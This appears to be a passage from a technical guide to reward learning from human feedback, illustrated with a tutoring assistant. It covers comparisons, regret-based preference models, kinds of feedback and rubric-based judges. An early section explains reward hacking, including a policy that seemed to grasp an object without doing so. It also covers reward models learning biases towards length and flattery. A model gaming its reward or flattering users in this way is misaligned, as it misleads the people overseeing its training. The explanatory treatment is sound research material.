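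These times do not carry over to the tutoring assistant. If a teacher needed a minute to read a conversation and two replies, 700 comparisons would take her nearly 12 hours. Showing her less text might not help much. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand the situation even in a very short clip, and that for longer clips the time grew in proportion to length. They used the shortest clips for which understanding the situation no longer took up most of the time. To reduce the time the teacher spends understanding each conversation, the developer could have her read it once and compare several pairs of replies to it.

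The experiments also showed why the comparisons have to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg explain in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that a policy keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model must score situations that nobody has judged and may score some of them too highly. The policy can then earn a high score without meeting the requirement, which is called reward hacking. New comparisons let people correct these scores, but only if they can see what is wrong. People could not see, for example, that a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

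### Choosing pairs by disagreement

A policy can produce far more pairs than anyone can judge, so Christiano and colleagues showed people the pairs for which three reward models' predicted answers varied most. They trained each model on a different random sample of the comparisons collected so far, and drew ten candidate pairs for every pair they planned to show.

Suppose the three models give reply A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of beating reply B. At least two of them must be badly wrong about this pair, and the teacher's answer will help correct them. Choosing pairs on which the models disagree takes less computation than calculating the expected information gain of each question, and can be used in its place.

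Selecting pairs by disagreement did not always work. In some tasks, the policy learned better when the researchers picked pairs at random. They call their measure a crude approximation and do not explain the individual failures. One possible reason is that reward models also disagree about strange or confusing pairs, which people cannot judge reliably. Selection may also leave the reward model with too few ordinary pairs. A developer can guard against both problems by choosing some pairs at random, and can use those pairs to check whether selection is helping.

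### Reward so far or regret

Adding up the rewards within a clip assumes that people judge clips by what happens in them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that people respond instead to regret, meaning how far the choices in a clip fall short of the best available:

regret = best total possible from the start of the clip − (reward in the clip + best total possible from where it ends).

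Consider a game in which a delivery van loses 1 point for each ordinary move and earns 50 for the move that reaches its destination. The van starts five squares away, so its best possible total is 46. In one clip it drives two squares towards the destination, and in the other it drives two squares away. Both clips score −2, so a model based on reward so far predicts that people will split evenly. But the van can still finish with 46 points after the first clip and only 42 after the second, which is 0 and 4 points short of the best possible total. These shortfalls are the clips' regrets. With less regret counting as better, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

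*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what goes wrong when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by the reward accumulated so far. The algorithm learns a number for each move that measures how good the move was compared with the best alternative, rather than how much reward it brought, but training still treats that number as a reward.

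The two accounts agree when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no luck. Two finished essays on the same question come close to meeting these conditions, but two excerpts from a tutoring conversation do not. In one excerpt, the assistant gives a heavy hint and the pupil types 5/6. In the other, it asks a good question and the pupil is still thinking when the excerpt ends. A teacher who judges by what has happened so far picks the first, but one who judges the assistant's choices may well pick the second.

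### Training people to answer as the model assumes

An engineer who finds such a mismatch can change the formula or change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested the second option in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game like the one above. All participants learned the rules and what everything was worth, then compared pairs of short routes, most of them three moves long. The researchers tried to steer some people towards judging routes by reward so far and others towards judging them by regret, and left a control group alone. They checked whether the steered groups' answers fitted the intended formula better than the control group's did, and whether a reward learned from those answers led to near-perfect play more often.

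| What the researchers changed | Steering towards reward so far | Steering towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each route | Answers fitted better, and learning usually improved | Answers fitted better, and learning improved |
| Taught people to calculate the number, with practice and corrections | Answers fitted better, but learning got worse | Answers fitted better, and learning improved |
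| Taught people in one game, then asked about another | Answers fitted better, and learning improved | No clear change in answers, but learning improved |
| Changed only the question | Answers fitted slightly better, and learning improved | The change in answers could be chance, but learning improved |

The first row shows only that people can be influenced, because nobody could display the true reward in a real project. The others are more practical, though their results come from nine or ten people per group. In the last row, the control question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. A developer could easily try this one, since it only requires changing a question.

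The one case where learning got worse is due to a weakness in the formula. If every route has three moves, adding a constant to the reward for each move doesn't change any predicted answer. But it can change the best strategy, because if the reward per move is high enough, the van should never arrive. To rule this out, the data must include some routes that finish early.

This kind of training could be seen as changing the stakeholder to suit the method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how a person turns their underlying reward into answers, not the reward itself. They also point out that small choices in an interface influence answers anyway. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in 2017 when they told people to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they could see. That instruction pushes people towards judging clips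 by the reward collected so far.

The reply is convincing for the delivery game, where the researchers had set the reward themselves and could check what people's answers revealed about it. Nobody can make that check for a tacit requirement, and a teacher whose criteria are still forming might absorb the rule she has practised. People trained on regret also reported agreeing with their rule more often than people trained on reward so far, averaging 6.3 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale. In the second game, untrained people's answers fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted reward so far.

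It therefore seems safer to steer people towards the rule they already tend to follow and use a formula that matches it. Regret is harder to compute than reward so far, because the algorithm must estimate the best possible outcome from every situation. For the tutoring assistant, the developer can at least ask "Which reply is the better choice at this point?" and hide what the pupil wrote next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting answers to both kinds of question. Answers based on reward so far show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

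### How developers use comparisons in 2026

Lambert describes comparisons as a standard but expensive part of training language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for about 5,000 comparisons cost $36 at the American minimum wage. In Lambert's example, a small contract with a data company now costs about $500,000. The company delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer may discard much of the early material while the two sides refine the instructions. Developers try to collect judgements on outputs from the model they are training or a close relative, because models differ in the outputs they tend to produce. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

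Many comparison forms now also have people rate how much better one reply is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers often reduce the rating to a win or loss before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Some products also collect comparisons from ordinary users by showing two replies and asking which they prefer. This would work badly for the tutoring assistant, since a pupil may prefer the reply that gives the answer away.

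Many teams now replace some or all human comparisons with judgements from AI models, and nobody outside the leading companies knows what mixture those companies use. Developers can also create pairs automatically when part of a requirement can be checked. They might have a model reply to a pupil with and without the instruction "do not give the answer away", then mark the reply with the instruction as better. The training example must include the instruction, or the policy cannot learn what made that reply better. Teachers can then spend their time on pairs that no rule can settle.

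Direct preference optimisation became popular after 2023, helped by open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. Lambert recalls that in 2024 it excited researchers as much as reinforcement learning did in 2025. Teams that train this way can still use reward models to rank or filter finished outputs.

Fitting a reward model well is still difficult. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on public comparisons from Anthropic's early work on AI assistants. None reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Also giving the models the reply's length, how toxic it was, whether it refused the request, and how closely it matched the prompt raised the best result to 0.84. Some of the remaining error probably comes from people disagreeing about close cases, so even an ideal reward model would fall short of 1.

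A reward model can also predict choices well for the wrong reasons. Lambert lists several biases that models pick up from people's comparisons, including preferences for long replies, certain formatting, good openings and flattery. If the teacher's preferred replies happen to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. Before training the policy, the developer can check for this by adding a few empty sentences to replies the teacher has already judged and seeing whether their scores go up. If they do, the teacher can judge more pairs that separate length from quality, as she did when her demonstrations fitted several rewards.

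## Choosing and combining kinds of feedback

Comparisons are so common that many researchers use "learning from human feedback" to mean learning from comparisons. But a teacher can also write a reply herself, rate one, edit one, or name a feature that makes replies better or worse. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 141 papers on such feedback in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that feedback must both let people express what they know and take a form an algorithm can learn from.

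| Kind | What the stakeholder must be able to do | Main cost | What the learner finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Produce a good output | An expert's time for every example | This output is at least as good as the others she could have produced |
| Comparison | Recognise the better of two outputs | Reading two outputs to give one answer | Which is better, but not by how much or whether either is good |
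| Rating | Judge one output against a standard | Keeping the standard steady | Roughly how good the output is |
| Correction | Find a fault and fix it | Editing time, which grows with the fault | The edited version is better, and where the fault was |
| Description of a feature | Say what matters and how much | Checking the statement against cases | How to value every output that has the feature |

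If two replies would both humiliate the pupil, a teacher can rate both as bad, whereas a comparison records only which is better. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on such ratings in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The model scores every output, and the algorithm sets the boundaries between rating levels to match how often the teacher used each level. If she rated 20 of 100 replies "bad", the first boundary falls just above the 20 lowest scores. Training then adjusts the scores so that each reply is more likely to fall in the level she gave it.

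A description applies to many outputs at once, but it captures only the part of a requirement that the teacher can put into words. It may also be wrong. For example, people's rankings of what mattered to them in news articles predicted their choices poorly.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula for all these kinds of feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as an option *c* that the person picked from a set *C*, and assumes that she is more likely to pick options that lead to a higher reward:

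*P*(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β*r*(ψ(*c*))) ÷ sum over all options *c*′ in *C* of exp(β*r*(ψ(*c*′))).

The grounding function ψ turns an option into behaviour that the reward *r* can score. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the best option, from random choice at 0 to almost no mistakes at very high values.

| Feedback | Set of options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
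| Comparison | The two replies on the screen | The reply itself |
| Demonstration | Every reply she could have written | The reply itself |
| Correction | Every edit she could have made to the assistant's reply | The reply after the edit |

With two options and β at 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. With every possible reply in the set, it is the maximum-entropy formula from inverse reinforcement learning, provided the original model favours no reply over another. When a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm, the set contains every push they could have given, and the grounding spreads the chosen push smoothly along the arm's path. A developer can instead put only the original and corrected versions in the set, which makes the correction a comparison.

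In a comparison, the software shows the person the options, but for a demonstration or a correction, the developer has to guess which options the person considered. Suppose a teacher with 30 seconds per reply fixes a false equation and leaves a cold tone unchanged. If the developer assumes that she considered every possible rewrite, the learning algorithm will infer that she approves of the tone. *HelpSteer3* (2025) reports a similar problem with people who edited a model's replies using other people's written feedback. When the editors disagreed with the feedback, the researchers usually found that the feedback was right. The researchers suspect that the editors overlooked faults that would have taken a lot of work to fix. Treating a correction as a comparison avoids part of this problem, because the developer then assumes only that the edited reply is better than the original.

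Ratings also depend on what the person expected. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot based on how well it did compared with what they expected. A teacher may therefore rate the same reply "good" in the first week and "poor" in the fourth, because the assistant has improved and the teacher expects more.

To combine kinds of feedback, the learner multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind. This assumes that each piece of feedback depends on the reward and not on the other pieces. The teacher's choice of which kind to give can also be informative. If she could have edited a reply but wrote a new one, she probably thought a small edit wouldn't be enough.

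### Reliability and the value of a question

Jeon and colleagues also had a program choose which kind of feedback to request by calculating the expected information gain of each. In their simulations, demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) had already used that order with robots.

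*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) showed that this order is not always best. Demonstrations are the most informative kind of feedback when people are reliable, but comparisons can be more informative when people make many mistakes. An invented example shows why. A developer has four equally likely theories of what the teacher wants, and each favours a different reply. The teacher could write any of 100 replies, 96 of which fit none of the theories. Under each theory, the favoured reply scores 1 and all the others score 0.

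| Reliability | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from comparing two of the four replies |
|---|---|---|
| High (β = 10) | 2.0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Low (β = 1) | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |

An unreliable teacher will probably write one of the 96 uninformative replies, but a comparison can exclude them all. Even with a reliable teacher, a comparison gives more information per minute if writing a reply takes her more than four times as long as comparing two, at least for the first question.

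Ghosal and colleagues tested seven people in a navigation game, telling them which goals to pursue so that the true reward was known. People made far more mistakes in demonstrations, where the controls were deliberately slippery, than in comparisons. Estimating β separately for each kind of feedback improved learning from demonstrations, and it helped especially when a program chose which kind to request. If a developer cannot estimate β, a low guess is safer than a high one, because a high guess makes the learner give too much weight to people's mistakes. The calculations did not account for people's time and mental effort.

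### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. In six of the environments a robot learned to move its body, in three a car drove in traffic, and in one a robot arm swept an object into place. A program produced all the feedback, using either the environment's programmed reward or expert policies trained on that reward. Each dataset had 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 descriptions.

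| Kind | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Ratings | Divided the clips' total rewards into ten equal ranges, numbered 1 to 10 |
| Comparisons | Picked the clip with the higher reward, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstrations | Recorded an expert policy and treated its clip as better than random behaviour |
| Corrections | Had an expert policy redo a clip from the same start, and kept the result if it was better |
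| Descriptions | Grouped similar moments into clusters and gave each cluster's average reward |
| Descriptive preferences | Picked the cluster with the higher average reward |

Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then a policy on each reward model. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best policies, although demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. Across the environments, other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons. In three environments, some kinds produced policies as good as the experts. For the swimming robot and a four-legged one, however, the policies were much worse than those trained on the true reward.

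Descriptions probably succeeded largely because of the simulation. Each description gave the learner the average true reward for a type of moment, while each comparison gave it one choice covering up to 100 steps. No teacher could supply such numbers for a tacit requirement, and the researchers acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect in practice.

Adding errors to the feedback generally reduced the reward models' agreement with the true reward. Agreement fell most for ratings and comparisons and was more stable for descriptions. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final policy, particularly with corrections, perhaps because they stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences. With fewer items, comparisons still worked relatively well, while ratings and descriptions did noticeably worse. That test may have been unfair to ratings and descriptions, since the researchers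 had calculated the rating ranges and clusters from the full dataset.

Combining all six kinds of feedback by averaging their reward models' scores matched the best single kind for one running robot, but did no better than the average single kind for a two-legged walker. In a smaller preliminary experiment, every pair of kinds without corrections did better than either kind alone, and corrections were the worst kind on their own. This is a reason to test each kind separately before adding it to the mixture.

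Because the feedback was simulated, these experiments cannot show how much effort it would take people to provide it. At one minute each, 10,000 ratings would take a teacher about 167 hours. The experiments also cannot show which kinds of feedback people find tiring, or how many mistakes they would make with each.

### What unlimited comparisons could settle

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) proved that a teacher who compares all possible behaviours leaves less ambiguity about the reward than one who gives unlimited demonstrations or unlimited corrections. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and measured ambiguity as the volume of weights that the feedback has not ruled out.

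In the proof, a demonstration implies that the best behaviour beats every alternative from the same starting point. Each of these implications is a comparison, so a complete set of comparisons includes everything that demonstrations could reveal. The complete set also ranks pairs of bad behaviours, which demonstrations never do. The proof allows comparisons between behaviours from different starting points, whereas a correction compares two behaviours from the same one.

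The result also requires a teacher who never makes a mistake, and at least one comparison that the other feedback does not imply. For the tutoring assistant, comparing across starting points would mean asking whether giving a calm pupil a hint is better than giving an upset pupil a worked sum. Developers usually compare replies to the same message, as direct preference optimisation requires. Without comparisons across starting points, the proof does not show that comparisons have any advantage over unlimited corrections.

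The proof also does not show that comparisons take less effort than demonstrations, since it allows an unlimited number of comparisons and ignores the effort of making them. Larian and colleagues also tested budgets of 1 to 20 items in a small grid world. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every budget, and comparisons came close only at about 15 items or more. The budgets were set in items rather than minutes, so these results do not show that demonstrations take less effort either.

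They also proved that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave ambiguity that matters in another. If the teacher never sees an upset pupil, none of these kinds of feedback can reveal how much weight she gives to a pupil's distress. In tests with 50 layouts, 10 of them held out, choosing informative layouts and items led to better behaviour on the held-out layouts than choosing at random. The selection method needs a teacher who knows the exact reward, so a developer cannot use it directly for a tacit requirement. The advice to vary the cases still applies.

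### Studies with real people

Few studies compare kinds of feedback from real people, and most are small. White and colleagues found that ratings could train simulated robots better than comparisons could, and that people considered rating less demanding, discouraging and frustrating than comparing. The best number of rating levels is uncertain. In their simulated tests, five or six levels worked best for a walking robot, but two or three did better for a four-legged one.

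In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of simulated robots and reported an average workload of only 2.05 out of 7. Some used a rating level for just one clip, which gives the learner little information about that level. Rating a tutoring reply may be harder, since people rated even a greeting inconsistently on a 100-point scale. A developer can start with three or four levels and attach an example reply to each.

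For text, people can mark or correct the faulty part of a reply instead of judging all of it. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) had people highlight passages, and built training pairs from revisions of those passages. Annotation took 9% longer than with ordinary comparisons, and the model's Elo rating, a chess-style score, was 1634 instead of 1612. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The ratings came from 263 human judgements, too few to rule out chance as the cause of such a small difference.

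*onPanda* (2026) tested a tool for correcting individual words or parts of words. Three people used this tool, a full-editing tool and a ranking tool on 21 image-description tasks. Word-level correction was faster and produced 7.43 training pairs per task, compared with 6 from ranking four outputs and 0.95 from full editing. Human judges preferred the results of word-level correction to those of full editing in 54.8% of pairs. The tools had different interfaces, so the type of feedback may not explain all of the difference.

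People can also combine kinds of feedback in practice. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) found that using all three kinds of feedback taught robot arms a task more accurately than methods that combined only two, particularly when the task was unexpected.

### Matching the feedback to the case

This evidence doesn't show which kind of feedback suits a particular teacher. The developer can find out by having her spend an hour on each of two kinds, training a reward model on each hour's feedback, and checking which model better predicts her choices on new pairs. It is also worth training a policy on each reward model and having her read its replies, because Metz and colleagues found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performed.

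The table suggests where to start.

| Case | Start with | Then add | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can demonstrate, few experts | Demonstrations, including rare cases | Comparisons of the trained policy's outputs | Each demonstration rules out many possible rewards, and comparisons can settle what remains |
| Can demonstrate, but with frequent mistakes | Comparisons | Demonstrations, with a low β | The learner should not treat a slip as a preference |
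| Can only recognise | Comparisons | Ratings with a few levels | Ratings show whether the better output is good enough |
| Most outputs are bad | Demonstrations, or ratings if she cannot demonstrate | Comparisons once some outputs are good | The winner of a comparison may still be bad |
| Outputs are nearly right, with local faults | Corrections | Written notes on faults too large to edit | Editors may leave large faults alone |
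| Can name a feature that matters | A description | Comparisons that vary the feature | Her choices may not match her description |

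## Turning judgements into written rubrics

A teacher's description of what matters to her may not match her choices, so a developer can instead derive the description from the choices. The result is a rubric, a list of written criteria, often weighted, for scoring outputs. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) add in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that a judge should be able to check each criterion separately and reach the same verdict on a second attempt. The teacher can read and correct a rubric, whereas a reward model trained on the same choices gives a score without a reason.

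### From choices to criteria

A language model can do most of the writing.

1. Show the model one comparison and ask how the two replies differ. Suppose the teacher preferred a reply that pointed out that the pupil had added the denominators, then asked whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. She rejected one that told the pupil to find a common denominator. The model might note that the preferred reply says what the pupil did, leaves the next step to the pupil and is longer.
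2. Have the model turn each difference into a criterion that a judge can check in a single reply.
3. Have a judge model apply each criterion to both replies in other comparisons. Keep the criteria that usually favour the reply she chose.
4. Merge criteria that overlap, and give each one a weight.
5. Have the judge model check new replies against the list and calculate a score.

Step 3 needs comparisons other than the one that produced the criterion. The model was given the teacher's preference in that one, so it could have explained her choice by any accidental difference between the replies. The table shows invented results for 40 other comparisons.

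| Candidate criterion | Favours her choice | Favours the other reply | Does not separate them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says what the pupil did | 22 | 3 | 15 | Keep |
| Leaves the last step to the pupil | 15 | 5 | 20 | Keep, and ask her about the five exceptions |
| Acknowledges the attempt | 9 | 4 | 27 | Keep for now, with a low weight |
| Uses the word "denominator" | 10 | 11 | 19 | Drop |
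| Is over 40 words long | 19 | 6 | 15 | Ask her whether length matters in itself |

Some useless criteria will pass this test by luck. A criterion with no connection to her choices would score nine to four or better about 13% of the time. If the model proposed 30 such criteria, about four would do that well. The developer should therefore retest the passing criteria on comparisons that were not used to select them.

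### Scoring a reply

Let *g*ᵢ be 1 if a reply meets criterion *i* and 0 if it does not, and let *w*ᵢ be the criterion's weight. The usual score is

score = (*w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

Suppose the first three criteria in the table have weights of 3, 2 and 1. A reply that says what the pupil did and acknowledges the attempt, but gives the whole answer, meets the first and third, so it scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. A criterion can also have a negative weight. If calling a mistake careless has a weight of −2, adding that remark to the same reply lowers its score to 2 out of 6.

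The language model can propose weights, or the developer can fit them to the teacher's choices using the Bradley-Terry model, with the weighted sum as each reply's score. A criterion then affects a prediction only if one reply meets it and the other does not. The developer can also fit weights to marks. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, used 1,240 chemistry answers that came with marks and a verdict on each criterion, but no weights. Regression gave weights close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions these explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. The markers had presumably been adding up points. A teacher who chooses by overall impression may have no such weights to recover.

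A weighted sum is also only appropriate if meeting some criteria can make up for failing others. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a reply that meets only the first criterion scores the same as one that meets only the other two. If the teacher clearly prefers one of these replies, the fault is in the weights or in the use of a sum, so adjusting the judge model won't help. The second criterion is also wrong for the upset pupil who needs to see the calculation worked through. The developer can write that exception into the criterion, or have the model write a separate rubric for each pupil's message.

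The judge model also makes mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch give it one criterion at a time, so that its verdicts don't influence each other, and let it answer that it cannot tell. On the chemistry answers, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human markers on 78.0% of verdicts, or 80.7% when the prompt included five marked examples. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, it matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. For four qualities with several levels, such as naturalness and helpfulness, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one level. It also identified only 14% of the replies labelled as too long. Before using a rubric as a reward, the developer should have the teacher apply each criterion to a few dozen replies and compare her verdicts with the judge's.

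### Checking criteria against the label

An early version of this method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2024), reversed Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trained a model using feedback based on a written list of principles. In the reversed process, a language model proposed principles that might explain people's choices, and the method kept a short list intended to let a model reproduce those choices.

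*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does something similar for image generation and editing, starting from as few as 100 labelled pairs of images. For each pair, a model writes five candidate rubrics to explain why one image was better, and a separate call checks whether each rubric leads to the original choice. About 87% passed on the first try. The model revised the others up to five times, and fewer than 4% never passed. It then merged the rubrics that passed into one. The check on each rubric is weaker than the one in step 3 because it uses the same pair that produced the rubric.

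The merged rubric raised three judge models' agreement with people's choices by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. Writing 20 candidates per pair instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy on one benchmark from 69.8% to 74.4%.

The rubric did little to reduce position bias, the tendency to favour an output because of where it appears. Without the rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 91.7% of pairs in their original order but only 61.5% with the images swapped. With it, agreement was 92.2% and 64.4%. When the model also saw examples of human choices with reasons for them, agreement rose to 95.2% and 86.3%. The examples came from the same benchmark's training data, which may have made them unusually helpful. Even so, such a large improvement is a good argument for recording the teacher's reasons along with her choices.

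The researchers then used the rubric-guided judge to train an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. The generator's score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, rose from 0.66 to 0.80. This before-and-after comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the rubric and how much from the judge model.

### Training the rubric writer

A language model that writes rubrics from a prompt alone won't necessarily write ones that help the judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one to do so in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their system, Rubric-ARM, has a writer that sees only the prompt and a judge that uses the resulting rubric to choose between two responses. Both start by imitating examples and are then trained in turn with reinforcement learning. Only one changes at a time, because otherwise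 a rubric that worked one moment might fail the next just because the judge had changed. The judge is rewarded for choosing the response labelled as better and for addressing every criterion, and the writer is rewarded if its rubric leads the judge to choose that response.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 out of 100 on tests of agreement with preference labels. An earlier system whose writer and judge were trained only to imitate examples averaged 70.1, and the same base model without training averaged 58.9. Training the writer before the judge lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4, probably because an untrained judge gives the writer unreliable rewards.

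Xu and colleagues also compared sources of preference labels for training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by direct preference optimisation. Some of the results they compared come from earlier papers.

| Source of labels | Checkable instructions (IFEval) | General preference (Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 41.0 |
| Skywork, an ordinary reward model | 76.0 | 47.9 |
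| RLCF, which uses checklists | 78.6 | 44.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 51.7 |

The checklists beat the ordinary reward model on instructions that a program can check, but did worse on general preference. This would be expected if checklists capture stated requirements better than tacit ones, although the systems also differ in other ways. Rubric-ARM did best on both. However, its rubric writer is rewarded for any criterion that leads the judge to the correct decision, whether or not a stakeholder would agree with it, so the teacher still has to read the criteria.

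### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written before training covers only what its writer foresaw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a chemistry rubric that gives 9 points for mentioning that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. A reply that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks.

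The OnlineRubrics method starts from human-written rubrics and extends them while the policy trains. For each prompt, it generates eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric does not cover and writes weighted criteria for them. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria to add.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for doing this. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. Then

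error in the training direction ≤ *G* × (sum of the sizes of the missing weights),

where *G* measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its adjustable numbers. If the teacher's real weights were 3, 2 and 1 and the rubric lacked the second criterion, adding it would reduce the limit on the error from 2*G* to zero. The result assumes that somebody could write every missing part as a criterion, which is the very thing in doubt for a tacit requirement.

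The method improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's results, but the size of the improvement depends on how one accounts for response length. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the policy's responses to a reference model's on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate after correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written rubrics and criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% |
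| Human-written rubrics and criteria from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Comparing pairs of responses produced more useful criteria than reading them one at a time. But after correction for length, the human-written rubrics gave no improvement, and the added criteria gave about two points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the added criteria raised accuracy from 36.2% to 38.1%.

No person judges which response in a pair is better, so the new criteria reflect what o3-mini treats as important. A developer training the tutoring assistant could first have the teacher pick the better response in some of the pairs, then have the model explain her choices.

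### A new rubric for each pair

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, go further and write a rubric for every pair of responses. Their system, OpenRS, uses an ordinary language model as the judge, with no extra training. The judge lists the differences between the two responses, then writes weighted criteria that fit those differences. For each criterion it gives a verdict *v* from −2, if the first response is much worse, to 2, if it is much better. The overall preference is

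*s* = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and verdicts of 1, −2 and 2, the weighted average is (3 − 4 + 2) ÷ 6, or 0.17, a slight preference for the first response. The judge never has to rate a response in isolation. A program checks requirements such as word limits separately.

Human choices shape the criteria for each pair only indirectly, through a written guideline that tells the judge how to write criteria and which faults are unacceptable. A second model proposes edits to the guideline, and the software keeps versions that make the judge agree more often with about 2,000 human choices. Experts can then add guidance for their own field. The table shows the judge's agreement with human choices on two benchmarks after Jia and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time.

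| Version of OpenRS | RewardBench v2 | Chinese part of PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| No list of differences before the criteria | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Criteria from the prompt alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| A separate score for each response | 86.1% | 76.2% |
| Original guideline, before the edits | 85.4% | 74.6% |

The judge chose better criteria after seeing the responses, much as people revise their criteria while grading. Jia and colleagues also trained a policy with OpenRS in place of an ordinary reward model. The policy's average score over five benchmarks rose from 68.4 to 71.3, but most of the gain came from a test of how well models judge writing. Its score fell from 82.2 to 81.2 on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding and is the closest of the five to a test of kindness.

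These systems solve different problems, so their scores do not show which is best.

| Method | When a model writes the criteria | What human choices do | Possible use for the tutoring assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | Once, before training | Supply differences to explain, and check the result | A first draft for the teacher to correct |
| Rubric-ARM | For each prompt | Train the writer and the judge | Many kinds of message and thousands of comparisons |
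| OnlineRubrics | Throughout training | Nothing directly, though people write the starting rubrics | Faults that appear only as the policy changes |
| OpenRS | For each pair | Improve the guideline for writing criteria | Replies whose merits depend heavily on the pupil |

### Lawyers who used both methods

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had experts judge the same work both with a rubric and by comparison, which none of the studies above did. It covered law, where much of what makes a document good is hard to list. Yang, Chen and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and included drafting a checklist for a share offering and finding weaknesses in a motion.

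Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents. To create known differences in quality, the researchers told it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including depth of analysis, precision and judgement. They made 50 versions of each document at each level. For each task, a lawyer saw one document from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task. Other legal experts had written and reviewed the rubrics.

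| Measure | Rubrics | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Pairs in which the lawyer favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

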